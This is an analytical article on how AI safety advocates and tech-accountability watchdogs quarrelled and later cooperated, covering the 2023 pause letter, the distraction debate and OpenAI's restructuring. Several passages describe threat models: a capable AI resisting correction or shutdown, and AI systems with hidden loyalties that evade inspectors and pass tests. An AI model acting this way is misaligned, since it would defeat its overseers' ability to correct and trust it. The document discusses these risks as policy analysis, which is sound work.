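# Alliances between AI safety advocates and tech-accountability watchdogs

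## Who the two groups are and why they fell out in 2023

AI safety advocates and tech-accountability watchdogs are two groups of campaigners, mostly US nonprofits, that want governments to restrain the companies building advanced AI. Safety advocates mainly fear a catastrophe, such as someone using AI to make a biological weapon or a system escaping human control. Watchdogs investigate, sue and lobby against large technology companies over market power, consumer harm, privacy, labour and children's safety, and they see AI largely as the latest product of firms they already distrusted. The two groups quarrelled openly in 2023. Since 2024 they have clashed at times, but they have also worked together on OpenAI's corporate restructuring, on state AI laws and against federal preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law).

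### The organisations and their methods

The Future of Life Institute is the safety organisation that appears most often in this history. Its founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). The Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy and works to bring more people into the field. The Alliance for Secure AI is a newer campaign group with the same main concern. Safety advocates typically test models for dangerous abilities, advise legislators as technical experts, and issue public warnings signed by eminent scientists.

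AI safety advocates focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and on the few companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their distinctive fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning. People find it hard to state exactly what they want a machine to do, as King Midas learned when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food. Almost any goal is also easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged, so a capable system with a badly specified goal would tend to resist correction. If it could also improve itself until it far surpassed humans at planning and persuasion,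 it could anticipate their attempts to shut it down. Much of the argument depends on this last step, which the critics of 2023 were least willing to accept.

The watchdogs are more numerous and more varied. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of AI companies, announced a "People's AI Action Plan" on behalf of more than 90 organisations. They included the consumer group Public Citizen, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Accountable Tech, the Tech Oversight Project, trade unions and environmental groups. AI Now's directors, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, complained of AI "that's used on us, not by us", a fair summary of the coalition's fears. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Center for AI Safety was listed as a member.

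The watchdogs usually work through litigation, investigations and complaints to regulators. Among them, anti-monopoly groups such as the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project rely mainly on antitrust, the American name for competition law, which forbids companies to abuse a monopoly or collude with rivals. All the watchdogs look out for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules or regulators meant to restrain them. A licence requirement is the standard example. A large company can afford to comply but a small competitor may not be able to, so the large company has a reason to ask for the rule.

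Some organisations fit neither description well. The Midas Project works like a watchdog, checking whether AI companies keep their promises, but many of the promises it cares about concern catastrophic risk. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, now shares its main concern with the safety advocates. Yet in October 2023 it joined the Future of Life Institute in an open letter on licensing AI, with the stated aim in its subtitle of addressing "both present harms and emerging threats", when most campaigners were choosing between the two.

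In a joint campaign, the two groups share something that either could withhold, such as a document, a lawsuit, a budget or the sponsorship of a bill. In a parallel campaign, they pursue the same target separately, and neither controls what the other does. Counting every parallel campaign as an alliance would make the two groups look much closer than they have been. In one early parallel campaign, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute publicly appealed to laboratories to stop training larger models. The same week, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy filed a complaint asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, to stop new releases of OpenAI's GPT models.

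### The pause letter

The quarrel began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

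Much of the rest of the letter was less dramatic and closer to what watchdogs already wanted. The signatories asked for regulators dedicated to AI, watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, an auditing system and liability for harm. They also distrusted executives. Decisions such as whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization", they wrote, "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

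Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed the letter in March; the institute's count later passed 31,000. The first work cited in the letter's footnotes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. The four did not welcome the citation of their paper, in which they had argued that large language models stitch together likely sequences of words without understanding them, and that building ever larger ones brings costs and biases that the builders neglect.

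On 31 March, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru founded, published their reply. The four supported the letter's call for watermarks, which they had also made themselves, and agreed that unelected tech leaders should not make the decisions about AI. They added that academics "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley" should not decide either, and that the people AI already harms should have a say, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and migrants under automated border surveillance. They objected to the picture of "powerful digital minds" because they thought it exaggerated what the software could do and shifted responsibility from its builders to the software itself. They wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and holding them responsible for what their products produce.

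Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she told the agency. She also thought it unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute's answer to this second objection was that regulators could use the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for power and set a threshold for it.

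The Future of Life Institute gave that answer in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published the same day as the four researchers' reply. The institute listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to labour and the concentration of economic power among the harms it took seriously. It said it had supported the European Union's AI Act and FTC action against misleading claims about AI, and it called present and future risks "not mutually exclusive challenges".

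The two documents are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Both sides wanted outside scrutiny and wanted companies held responsible for harm, but they disagreed about where the danger came from. Gebru and her co-authors argued that harm follows from what people and corporations choose to do, so the remedy is to hold the builders to account. The institute worried that the builders might be unable to predict or control what they had built. A regulator could act on both views at once, but in 2023 each side thought the other's diagnosis missed the point.

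### The extinction statement and "zero trust"

The distance grew two months later. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks and that a succinct statement might open up the discussion.

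The watchdogs cared more about who had signed the statement than about its single sentence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The pause letter had called for a halt that would have bound the last three signatories' companies. The statement they were willing to sign contained no demand for liability, disclosure or a halt that anyone could later have used against them.

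The organisers did try to head off the complaint that they were neglecting immediate risks, but these efforts drew far less notice than the word "extinction". In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, described misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks that society also had to grapple with. About a week later, the center wrote in its newsletter that it hoped "to build a broad coalition" and cited AI Now's work on legal liability with approval.

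The watchdogs' most developed answer came on 10 August, on the eve of the hacker convention DEF CON. In Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), a joint work with AI Now and EPIC, the three groups accused industry leaders of warning about extinction and calling for regulation in public, "all while privately lobbying against meaningful accountability measures" and releasing ever more powerful systems. "Zero trust" meant that lawmakers should assume no goodwill on the companies' part. The groups built the framework on three principles:

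- Agencies should enforce the laws that already exist, on discrimination, consumer protection and competition, at once and vigorously.
- New rules should draw bright lines that are easy to administer. The groups proposed outright bans on practices such as predictive policing and social scoring, and a ban on dominant cloud providers owning large commercial AI businesses.
- Companies should have to prove that their systems are not harmful, before release and after it. The groups' model was drug approval, though they stopped short of asking for a new agency on the pattern of the Food and Drug Administration.

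The proposal on cloud providers shows how different the two programmes were. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated the market for rented computing power, which is needed to train a large model, and they also sold AI of their own. The three groups thought this double role was driving the race, since each company was rushing out unsafe products to keep its lead, and they pointed to the railroads and banks that American law had once separated from neighbouring businesses. The pause letter also described a dangerous race, but it proposed an agreement among the competitors and did not address ownership.

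The two sides nearly agreed on the burden of proof, though. Both wanted developers to show that a powerful system was safe, the Future of Life Institute before they built it and the watchdogs before they sold it. The three groups even cited the companies' own warnings, arguing that a product whose makers say it carries existential risk deserves at least as much scrutiny as a new drug.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

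In these months the watchdogs charged that the safety advocates' talk of extinction distracts from present harm, flatters the companies, and invites rules that protect incumbents. Distraction was the charge most people repeated. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in a 2023 essay for Scientific American, wrote that corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and *Nature* urged readers in an editorial to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today.

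*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosopher's essay on risk assessment, responded to *Nature*. Its central question was why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already examined some of those connections in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), arguing that the political and social damage from existing systems could make other existential risks worse, so reducing present harm would also reduce the chance of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute cited that paper in the pause letter, in the same footnote as "Stochastic Parrots".

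"Why not both?" does not settle the charge, however, because attention is finite and a legislature that spends a session on one bill may not get to another. In 2023, hardly anyone on either side had measured whether concern about extinction takes attention away from bias or fraud, or draws more attention to AI in general.

Hoes and Gilardi did so the following year in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. All the participants were in the United States except for half of the second sample, which was British. Some read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were or how serious they would be.

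The items about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which respondents in every group of the final experiment rated as more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction items did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction charge predicts, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce it.

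Hoes and Gilardi tested how a few headlines affect members of the public who answer a questionnaire straight afterwards. The watchdogs had worried at least as much about whom officials invite, which problems they assign to staff, and what they fund. Some on the safety side therefore went too far in treating the study as settling the matter, as in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong that says the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, likewise says the experiments weigh against the claim that individuals are distracted but leave open whether the agendas of institutions are affected.

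The evidence about institutions is thinner and mixed. Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction charge into four effects that talk of extinction supposedly has: it raises hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debate, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. They find little support for any of these causal links. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, covered bias, fraud and job losses, and interest in AI ethics and funding for its organisations held up. They concede that Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk, which they think natural for an international meeting, and that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, so a watchdog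 might fairly give its verdict somewhat less weight. Even so, the people who made the distraction charge in 2023 seem to have presented a reasonable conjecture as a finding.

### Flattery and the protection of incumbents

The charge of flattery is roughly that a company warning the world about its own product is also telling investors that the product is immensely powerful, and looks responsible while doing so. A commentator in The Wire Science asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that it is far easier for an executive to point to a hypothetical threat than to repair the harm a product is doing now.

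This account of incentives is plausible, but it is little evidence of whether the warning is true. It also fits Hinton badly, since he left Google in 2023 mainly to criticise the industry freely. The evidence that warnings brought in money is weak too. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT excited investors and alarmed everyone else. The Future of Life Institute was more modest in its reply to the charge of hype than in its letter. It said it knew of no natural barrier to machines that could compete with people at almost any task, but allowed that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this". The underlying disagreement was about a forecast, and neither side could settle it in 2023 by examining the other's motives.

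The watchdogs had more evidence for their claim that talk of extinction invites rules that protect incumbents. Accountable Tech and its partners observed that executives had asked Congress to create a new agency and had praised proposals that would take years, while their companies kept releasing products and cutting their ethics teams. The watchdogs distrusted audits for a similar reason, since a regime that relies on auditors employed or hired by the company tends to strengthen large firms and burden small ones.

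The safety advocates were vulnerable to this argument because they were asking for some of the same things. The pause letter called for new regulators and an auditing system, and the institute's October letter with Encode had licensing in its title. The people overlapped as well. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made one of the fullest early cases for rules aimed at the most capable models, and its author notes disclosed that one contributor had worked as a contractor for OpenAI. Critics could see that the people proposing the rules and the people who would be subject to them knew each other well.

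None of that shows that the safety groups wanted to protect anyone, and some of their proposals would have put more burdens on AI developers. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page brief issued soon after the extinction statement, endorsed AI Now's position that developers of general-purpose AI must not escape liability through a standard legal disclaimer, and that regulators should scrutinise such models throughout their development. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute went further and asked for strict liability for the most advanced systems. This would fall hardest on the leading developers, who would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The institute also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what others post, does not protect AI providers.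 The Zero Trust groups had asked for the same clarification a year earlier.

The watchdogs had documented the executives' behaviour reasonably well, and they had good grounds to warn that licensing and weak audits could serve large companies. When they extended the charge to the safety advocates' intentions, they relied mostly on associations: who had signed alongside whom, who had worked for whom, and who had funded whom. The Musk Foundation, for example, was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

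### What each side still held against the other

At the start of 2025, the watchdogs' grievance was that safety advocates were still too willing to take companies at their word. In 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to work with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, on research into the safety of their models. Groups concerned with AI safety saw this as a step in the right direction. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner with US AI Safety Institute* (2024), the watchdog Accountable Tech focused on the vagueness of the word "safety" and the lack of clear regulation, while its director, Nicole Gill, stressed that the companies had to follow through on their promises. For an organisation whose slogan was "zero trust", such an agreement was worth little until somebody could enforce it. The older complaint about who gets to speak also persisted, because the people already living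 with automated decisions were still largely absent from the expert circles in which safety advocates did much of their work.

The safety advocates thought the watchdogs had never really answered their arguments. In January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues observed that critics had dismissed existential risk in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, but that hardly any scholarly work rigorously set out the case against it. To someone who believed that loss of control was a real possibility, asking who profits from the warning looked like a way of avoiding the subject.

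Tran (2025) writes in *The Age of AI Anxiety* that divisions between "safetyists" and "skeptics" often stalled regulation and left the debate to people who wanted none. Tran names no bill that failed for this reason, and in 2023 the companies had the money and access to resist regulation whether or not their critics agreed. Still, both groups spent part of that year explaining their positions, the safety advocates that they cared about bias and the watchdogs why extinction was the wrong subject, even though both wanted developers to be liable for the harm their systems cause.

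## The argument that shared distrust of executives can unite them

In 2023 the two groups argued mostly about which harms mattered most. Some campaigners have since proposed leaving that dispute unsettled, because both groups already agree about who should not be in charge. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI safety advocates do not trust the executives of frontier developers to decide alone how to build and release advanced AI.
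2. Tech-accountability watchdogs do not trust those executives either.
3. People who distrust the same executives can agree on how to restrain them, even if they expect different harms.
4. The two groups can therefore campaign together without first agreeing on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

The argument is attractive because neither group has to change the other's views. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, dismisses the prospect of AI far beyond human ability. He still wants intervention against the laboratories pursuing it, because he considers their people "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". A safety advocate who expects superintelligence within five years could sign the same petition as Newport.

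Few people would dispute that the watchdogs distrust the executives, but the claim is less certain for safety advocates, some of whom work for frontier developers. Key reported in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), an article for the AI publication Transformer, that safety researchers inside the laboratories have won substantial computing power for their work. People who take such jobs presumably trust their employers to some degree. The argument's most doubtful assumption is that shared distrust leads to shared remedies, since people can distrust the same executive for quite different reasons.

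### Character, incentives and legitimacy

Some campaigners distrust particular executives because they think these people break their promises, as critics say OpenAI's leaders have done. They think more honest successors would solve the problem.

Distrust of incentives is more general. It is the belief that anyone in the job would cut corners, because a company that stops to be careful loses ground to one that does not. Felix de Simone is an organiser at PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. He complained to Key that some safety advocates still see certain companies as "good guys", although all of them are in "the same race to the bottom". If he is right, replacing a chief executive would change little.

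Some campaigners distrust executives because they consider their power illegitimate. On this view, no private person should hold such power, however honest or careful, because the people it affects never agreed to it and cannot vote the holder out. The pause letter's objection to "unelected tech leaders" was of this kind. These campaigners would see a scrupulous executive with no competitors as close to the worst case, even though that executive would reassure campaigners who worry about character or incentives.

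Campaigners often make these objections together without distinguishing them. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, does so within a page. It warns against relying on the "character of those in power", then says that such people are "inevitably driven either to corruption or exile", and argues that the public should make the major decisions instead. A reader who cares about only one of the objections could approve of all of this, and later be surprised by what an ally asks for.

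| Remedy | Distrust of character | Distrust of incentives | Distrust of legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | For: outsiders can check promises | Partly for: corner-cutting becomes visible but may still pay | Partly for: the public sees decisions but does not make them |
| Liability | For: recklessness and deceit can cost money | For: corner-cutting costs every company money | Weakly for: the company pays afterwards but still decides |
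| Outside audits | For: nobody has to take the company's word | For, if the auditor does not depend on the company | Weakly for, unless a public body can act on the findings |
| Break-up | Little reason: there are more executives to watch | Divided: for, if monopoly is the problem; against, if the race is | For: no company holds so much power |
| Public ownership | Divided: are officials more honest? | Partly for: the profit motive goes, but states race too | Divided: for, if the public gains control; against, if one leader does |
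| A halt | For, until trustworthy people are in charge | For, if it binds every competitor | Divided: for, if a public authority orders it; against, if executives arrange it |

Disclosure, liability and outside audits have some appeal to people who distrust AI executives, whatever their reasons. Breaking up AI companies, taking them into public ownership and halting AI development are more divisive proposals because they would change who controls AI or whether anyone builds it.

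Suppose two campaigners both distrust the incentives of AI companies. One, who works for an anti-monopoly group, blames the race on the dominant cloud companies, as the Zero Trust groups did, and wants to break them up. The other, a safety advocate, expects a break-up to add competitors to the race and would rather let the companies agree to slow down, which the anti-monopoly campaigner would call a cartel. Their shared distrust does not resolve their disagreement about whether competition makes AI more dangerous.

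People also disagree about who can legitimately control AI. Public ownership would take it out of private hands, but would also give a government control of an extremely powerful technology. The 2026 essay favours "public oversight" of AI, but its author is "not thrilled" at the idea of the US government nationalising the technology.

### Power as the common concern

The strongest support for an alliance comes from writers in each group who treat concentrated power as the central problem. Among the watchdogs, *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), AI Now's survey of the industry, addresses everyone fighting corporate consolidation and "tech oligarchy". People from Public Citizen, the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project contributed or gave feedback. The survey is much less concerned with whether ChatGPT is useful than with whether OpenAI's "unaccountable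 power", linked to Microsoft's monopoly, is good for society.

Brennan and colleagues trace the largest technology companies' power to a technical change around 2012, when it became clear that existing methods improved a great deal with more data and computation. These companies already controlled much of both, as well as the routes to customers, so the change favored them. The companies that looked like challengers in 2023 ended up depending on them. Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. When the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues took the offer as evidence that AI start-ups cannot reach enough customers without a large company's infrastructure.

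None of this requires AI to be dangerous in the safety advocates' sense, or even to work well. The authors called the AI market of mid-2025 a bubble. They regarded artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that can do most of what people can) as a "mythology" that helps the companies claiming to build it. Their remedies included breaking up big companies, organising workers and enacting a "zero trust" agenda. They also hoped to "reclaim a positive agenda" for innovation that did not centre on AI.

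On the safety side, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) accepted the forecast that AI Now rejected. It considered it plausible that within five or ten years AI would surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, among other things. It argued that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, and that AI that did their jobs would remove this limit on a ruler's power.

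Forethought described three ways AI could help a small group seize a state. AI workers could be openly loyal to one leader, they could have a hidden loyalty that inspectors miss, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. These dangers can reinforce each other. A chief executive might replace his researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to build successors that are secretly loyal to him. The successors would pass that loyalty on to later versions, until one passed the army's tests and ran military equipment.

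This could happen without the AI escaping anyone's control. If researchers learn to make AI reliably pursue the goals they choose, an executive could have it pursue his own. Solving the technical problem that worries many safety advocates would therefore leave the watchdogs' problem unsolved. The watchdogs' problem could also plausibly worsen the safety advocates' problem, though this connection is weaker. A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI with power, which would make it easier for a system with goals of its own to take over.

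This was a forecast about systems that did not exist in 2025, and Forethought conceded that hiding such a loyalty in a prominent model would have been very difficult at the time. But a watchdog could support many of the remedies without believing the forecast. These included outside audits, disclosure of what a company's models can do and how it uses its computing power, security measures that bind even senior executives, and government purchases of military AI from several suppliers. Forethought also observed, as an antitrust lawyer might, that frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, because the initial cost is enormous and each extra customer costs little.

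The two works differ most over the state. AI Now wanted democratic institutions to contest the power of technology companies. Forethought was as worried about heads of state and generals as about chief executives, and it warned most gravely about a single national project that nobody could rival. It advised governments to avoid such a project "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks". A safety advocate who thinks a race between companies will end in catastrophe might decide that the project is necessary, and a watchdog might therefore think the exception undoes most of the advice.

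### Safety advocates argue about a broad coalition

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, wrote in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* in February 2026 that most people in AI safety favour broad coalition protests in theory but have misgivings when the time comes to work with groups that do not emphasise existential risk. His group was about to march through London with Pull the Plug, a new organisation concerned mainly with the present harms of AI.

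According to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* (2026), the march drew about 300 people at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. One speaker, Rachael Kent, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's offices, the master of ceremonies asked the marchers whether they trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and each time they shouted "no". Other marchers had come because of data centres or AI companies' use of artists' work. Shared distrust helped bring people to the march, but they needed to agree on much less to protest together than they would to support a bill.

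Supporters of this approach think safety advocates are too few to win alone. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) cites a survey in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that organised constituencies will shape the result. He regards lost jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of an "unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives", and thinks safety advocates have been fighting the same group from another angle.

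John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains existential risk to the public, is equally practical. He cares most about extinction but believes campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum cites a small example, the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition. Its members include a university effective altruism group, the University of Pittsburgh's Democrats and two unions of about 1,000 people each. The author could not yet point to anything the coalition had won.

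*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), by the policy writer Anton Leicht, makes the fullest opposing case. Leicht argues that the arguments about loss of control are too complicated to recruit a crowd, so organisers will draw on fears about jobs, the environment and large corporations. People who join a movement become attached to its demands and tend to see any change as betrayal, but useful safety policy keeps changing. A movement built on stopping AI development at GPT-4's level of ability, for example, would already have had an unworkable demand when he wrote.

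Road-safety campaigners can use death counts to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits, but safety advocates have no such measure for the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expected general hostility to corporations to take over the movement, while politicians satisfied it with measures that did little about catastrophe. He also feared that opponents would dismiss real public support as manufactured and blame serious policy organisations for the protesters' worst behaviour.

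Leicht's argument is persuasive about mass movements but weaker against alliances between professional organisations. Public Citizen and Encode both employ people who can read an amendment and change their position overnight. Leicht preferred narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, and praised Encode for combining its identity as a youth organisation with support for laws against sexual images of children. Guilt by association is still a danger, partly for partisan reasons. A reader commenting at Transformer pointed out that a purely left-wing movement would not influence a right-wing administration. Many watchdogs belong to the left, so appearing beside them could hurt a safety group's lobbying of Republicans.

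### Conflationary alliances

When Miller announced the London march, some safety advocates who replied worried about "conflationary alliances". The term comes from a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2023), *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. Between 2008 and 2018, Critch asked roughly thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by consciousness. He remembered 17 different answers, including introspection, the experience of pleasure and pain, and the sense of balance. Almost everyone agreed that consciousness was valuable, and most were surprised by what others meant by it.

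Critch used the new term for an alliance that people can form only because they use one word for several different things. The more meanings the word covers, the larger the alliance can become. To last, its members have to avoid defining the word, whether deliberately or out of habit, because a clear definition would divide them into factions. Critch suggested that "safety" and "alignment" might be such words, but did not argue that they are.

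His interviews are modest evidence, because he took few notes, reported the answers from memory, and described his account of alliances as his own attempt to make sense of them. Still, the idea fits the London march fairly well. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI's international organisation, told the marchers that people with very different concerns had reached the same conclusion: "slow down". Fournes wanted a pause in frontier development, but an illustrator might use those words to mean that companies should stop copying her work, and someone living near a data centre might want fewer of them. A government could meet both of those demands without slowing frontier development.

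Campaigners can mean different things by "distrust", just as they can by "slow down". If one means that Sam Altman is dishonest and another means that no company should own such a technology, they will agree while Altman runs OpenAI, but if he resigns, only the second will still object.

However, people who disagree can form an alliance without it being conflationary. If they state their differences openly and agree on the text of a particular demand, being clear about their views will not end the alliance. Miller took some precautions of this kind. PauseAI UK had its own sign-up page and its own demands, centred on slowing frontier development, so the march was partly a joint campaign and partly two parallel ones.

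One reply to Miller raised a harder objection. The policies that would help most, such as strict limits on private ownership of AI chips or a treaty with China, are so drastic that politicians will adopt them only if they understand the danger accurately. In that case, talk about other harms uses up attention that safety advocates need. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum drew the opposite lesson from the 2024 veto of a moderate California bill. If companies can defeat even a mild measure, it argued, safety advocates need public pressure to get anything at all. The choice between these views depends largely on which policy a campaigner wants. An alliance could help pass a disclosure law while doing little to explain superintelligence.

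### Anger at executives

Campaigns against executives can also turn into hostility towards individuals. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives.

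According to Transformer, the suspect had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many social-media users applauded the attack, much as others had celebrated the killing of a health-insurance executive in 2024.

The suspect's reported writings were about extinction, so they do not suggest that anger at corporate power inspired him. The applause is more relevant to an alliance because it came largely from people outside the AI safety world, presumably including some whom a broad coalition hopes to recruit.

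Supporters of a coalition reply that organised politics gives angry people something better to do than turn to violence. They point to the climate movement, which warned of catastrophe for decades without producing the attacks on oil executives that one might have expected. The reply is reasonable, but nobody has properly tested it for AI, and the Altman case offers it little support. The suspect had posted on the chat server of an organised group that rejects violence, although posting there is very different from being organised by the group.

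Organisations can at least control their own language. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he called burning down the laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the wording. The reasons campaigners give for their distrust may also matter. Attacks on an executive's character give the public a person to hate. Campaigners who talk about incentives can argue that violence against an executive would change little, because any successor would face the same pressures.

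### The watchdogs' doubt about careful companies

Watchdogs have their own reservation about the alliance. Some safety advocates believe that someone will build extremely powerful AI whatever campaigners do, and hope that the most careful company builds it first. Watchdogs don't consider these advocates allies, because they see them as only choosing which company should hold the power.

This objection follows from Brennan and colleagues' position, though they did not state it explicitly. They listed Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, alongside Google and Meta as one of the few dominant firms. They wrote that trust in the benevolence of AI companies "is not a smart, informed, or credible option".

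Some safety researchers can see why outsiders are suspicious. Daniel Filan, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, compared the situation to people deeply worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies. Effective altruism (EA), the movement that supplied much of AI safety's early money and talent, has a particularly bad reputation among some of the people the alliance needs. According to Transformer, a former Biden official told Politico that on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil".

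The doubt is fair about only some safety advocates. De Simone rejects the idea of good and bad laboratories, and the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum accuses even the well-intentioned people at Anthropic of going back on their commitments. Forethought argues that the risk of a coup rises when one project has a long lead over the rest, which gives safety advocates another reason not to hope for a careful winner. A watchdog could find out where a prospective ally stands by asking whether a proposed rule should bind Anthropic as tightly as OpenAI.

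### When an alliance should hold

If shared distrust of executives unites the groups, they should cooperate most easily on disclosure, liability and independent audits, which campaigners have some reason to want no matter why they distrust executives. They should also cooperate well when companies try to remove rules or powers that both groups rely on, because they can defend those powers without agreeing on how to use them later.

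The allies are likely to split over proposals that change how many companies build frontier AI, or who owns them. An obvious example is a proposal to let rival companies legally coordinate a slowdown, which a safety advocate may see as restraint and an anti-monopoly group as collusion. They are also likely to split when a company with a reputation for care endorses a weak bill. Campaigners who object mainly to dishonest executives may trust the company's endorsement, while those who object to private power are likely to reject it.

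If the charge of conflation is right and an alliance depends on vague words, both groups will readily sign a broad declaration, but organisations will drop out as lawyers turn it into a bill with definitions and penalties. If the same organisations support both texts, and can say what the other side wants from each text, the charge is probably wrong about that alliance.

Party politics could also end an alliance, even if nobody's opinion of the executives changed. Safety groups that need Republican votes would leave if the campaign became identified with the left, and their departures should follow elections and committee votes more closely than new revelations about a company. It would be stronger evidence against the argument from distrust if the groups stayed apart even on a simple disclosure bill, or if organisations that trust the executives joined these campaigns just as readily as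 those that do not.

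## The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its founding nonprofit's control of its business. Opposition grew into the first large campaign in which AI safety advocates and watchdogs worked together. The safety advocates feared that a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would no longer have to put safety before profit, while watchdogs, unions and charities feared that investors would take wealth and power that belonged to the public. Both groups could appeal to the same legal duty, so they did not have to agree about the risks of extinction or monopoly.

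### The charity and its safeguards

A charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose. Donors and the public usually have little power to enforce this in court, so American states give the job to their attorneys general. OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015, as a nonprofit whose purpose is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has authority because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets in his state. Both officials could therefore intervene without a new law about AI.

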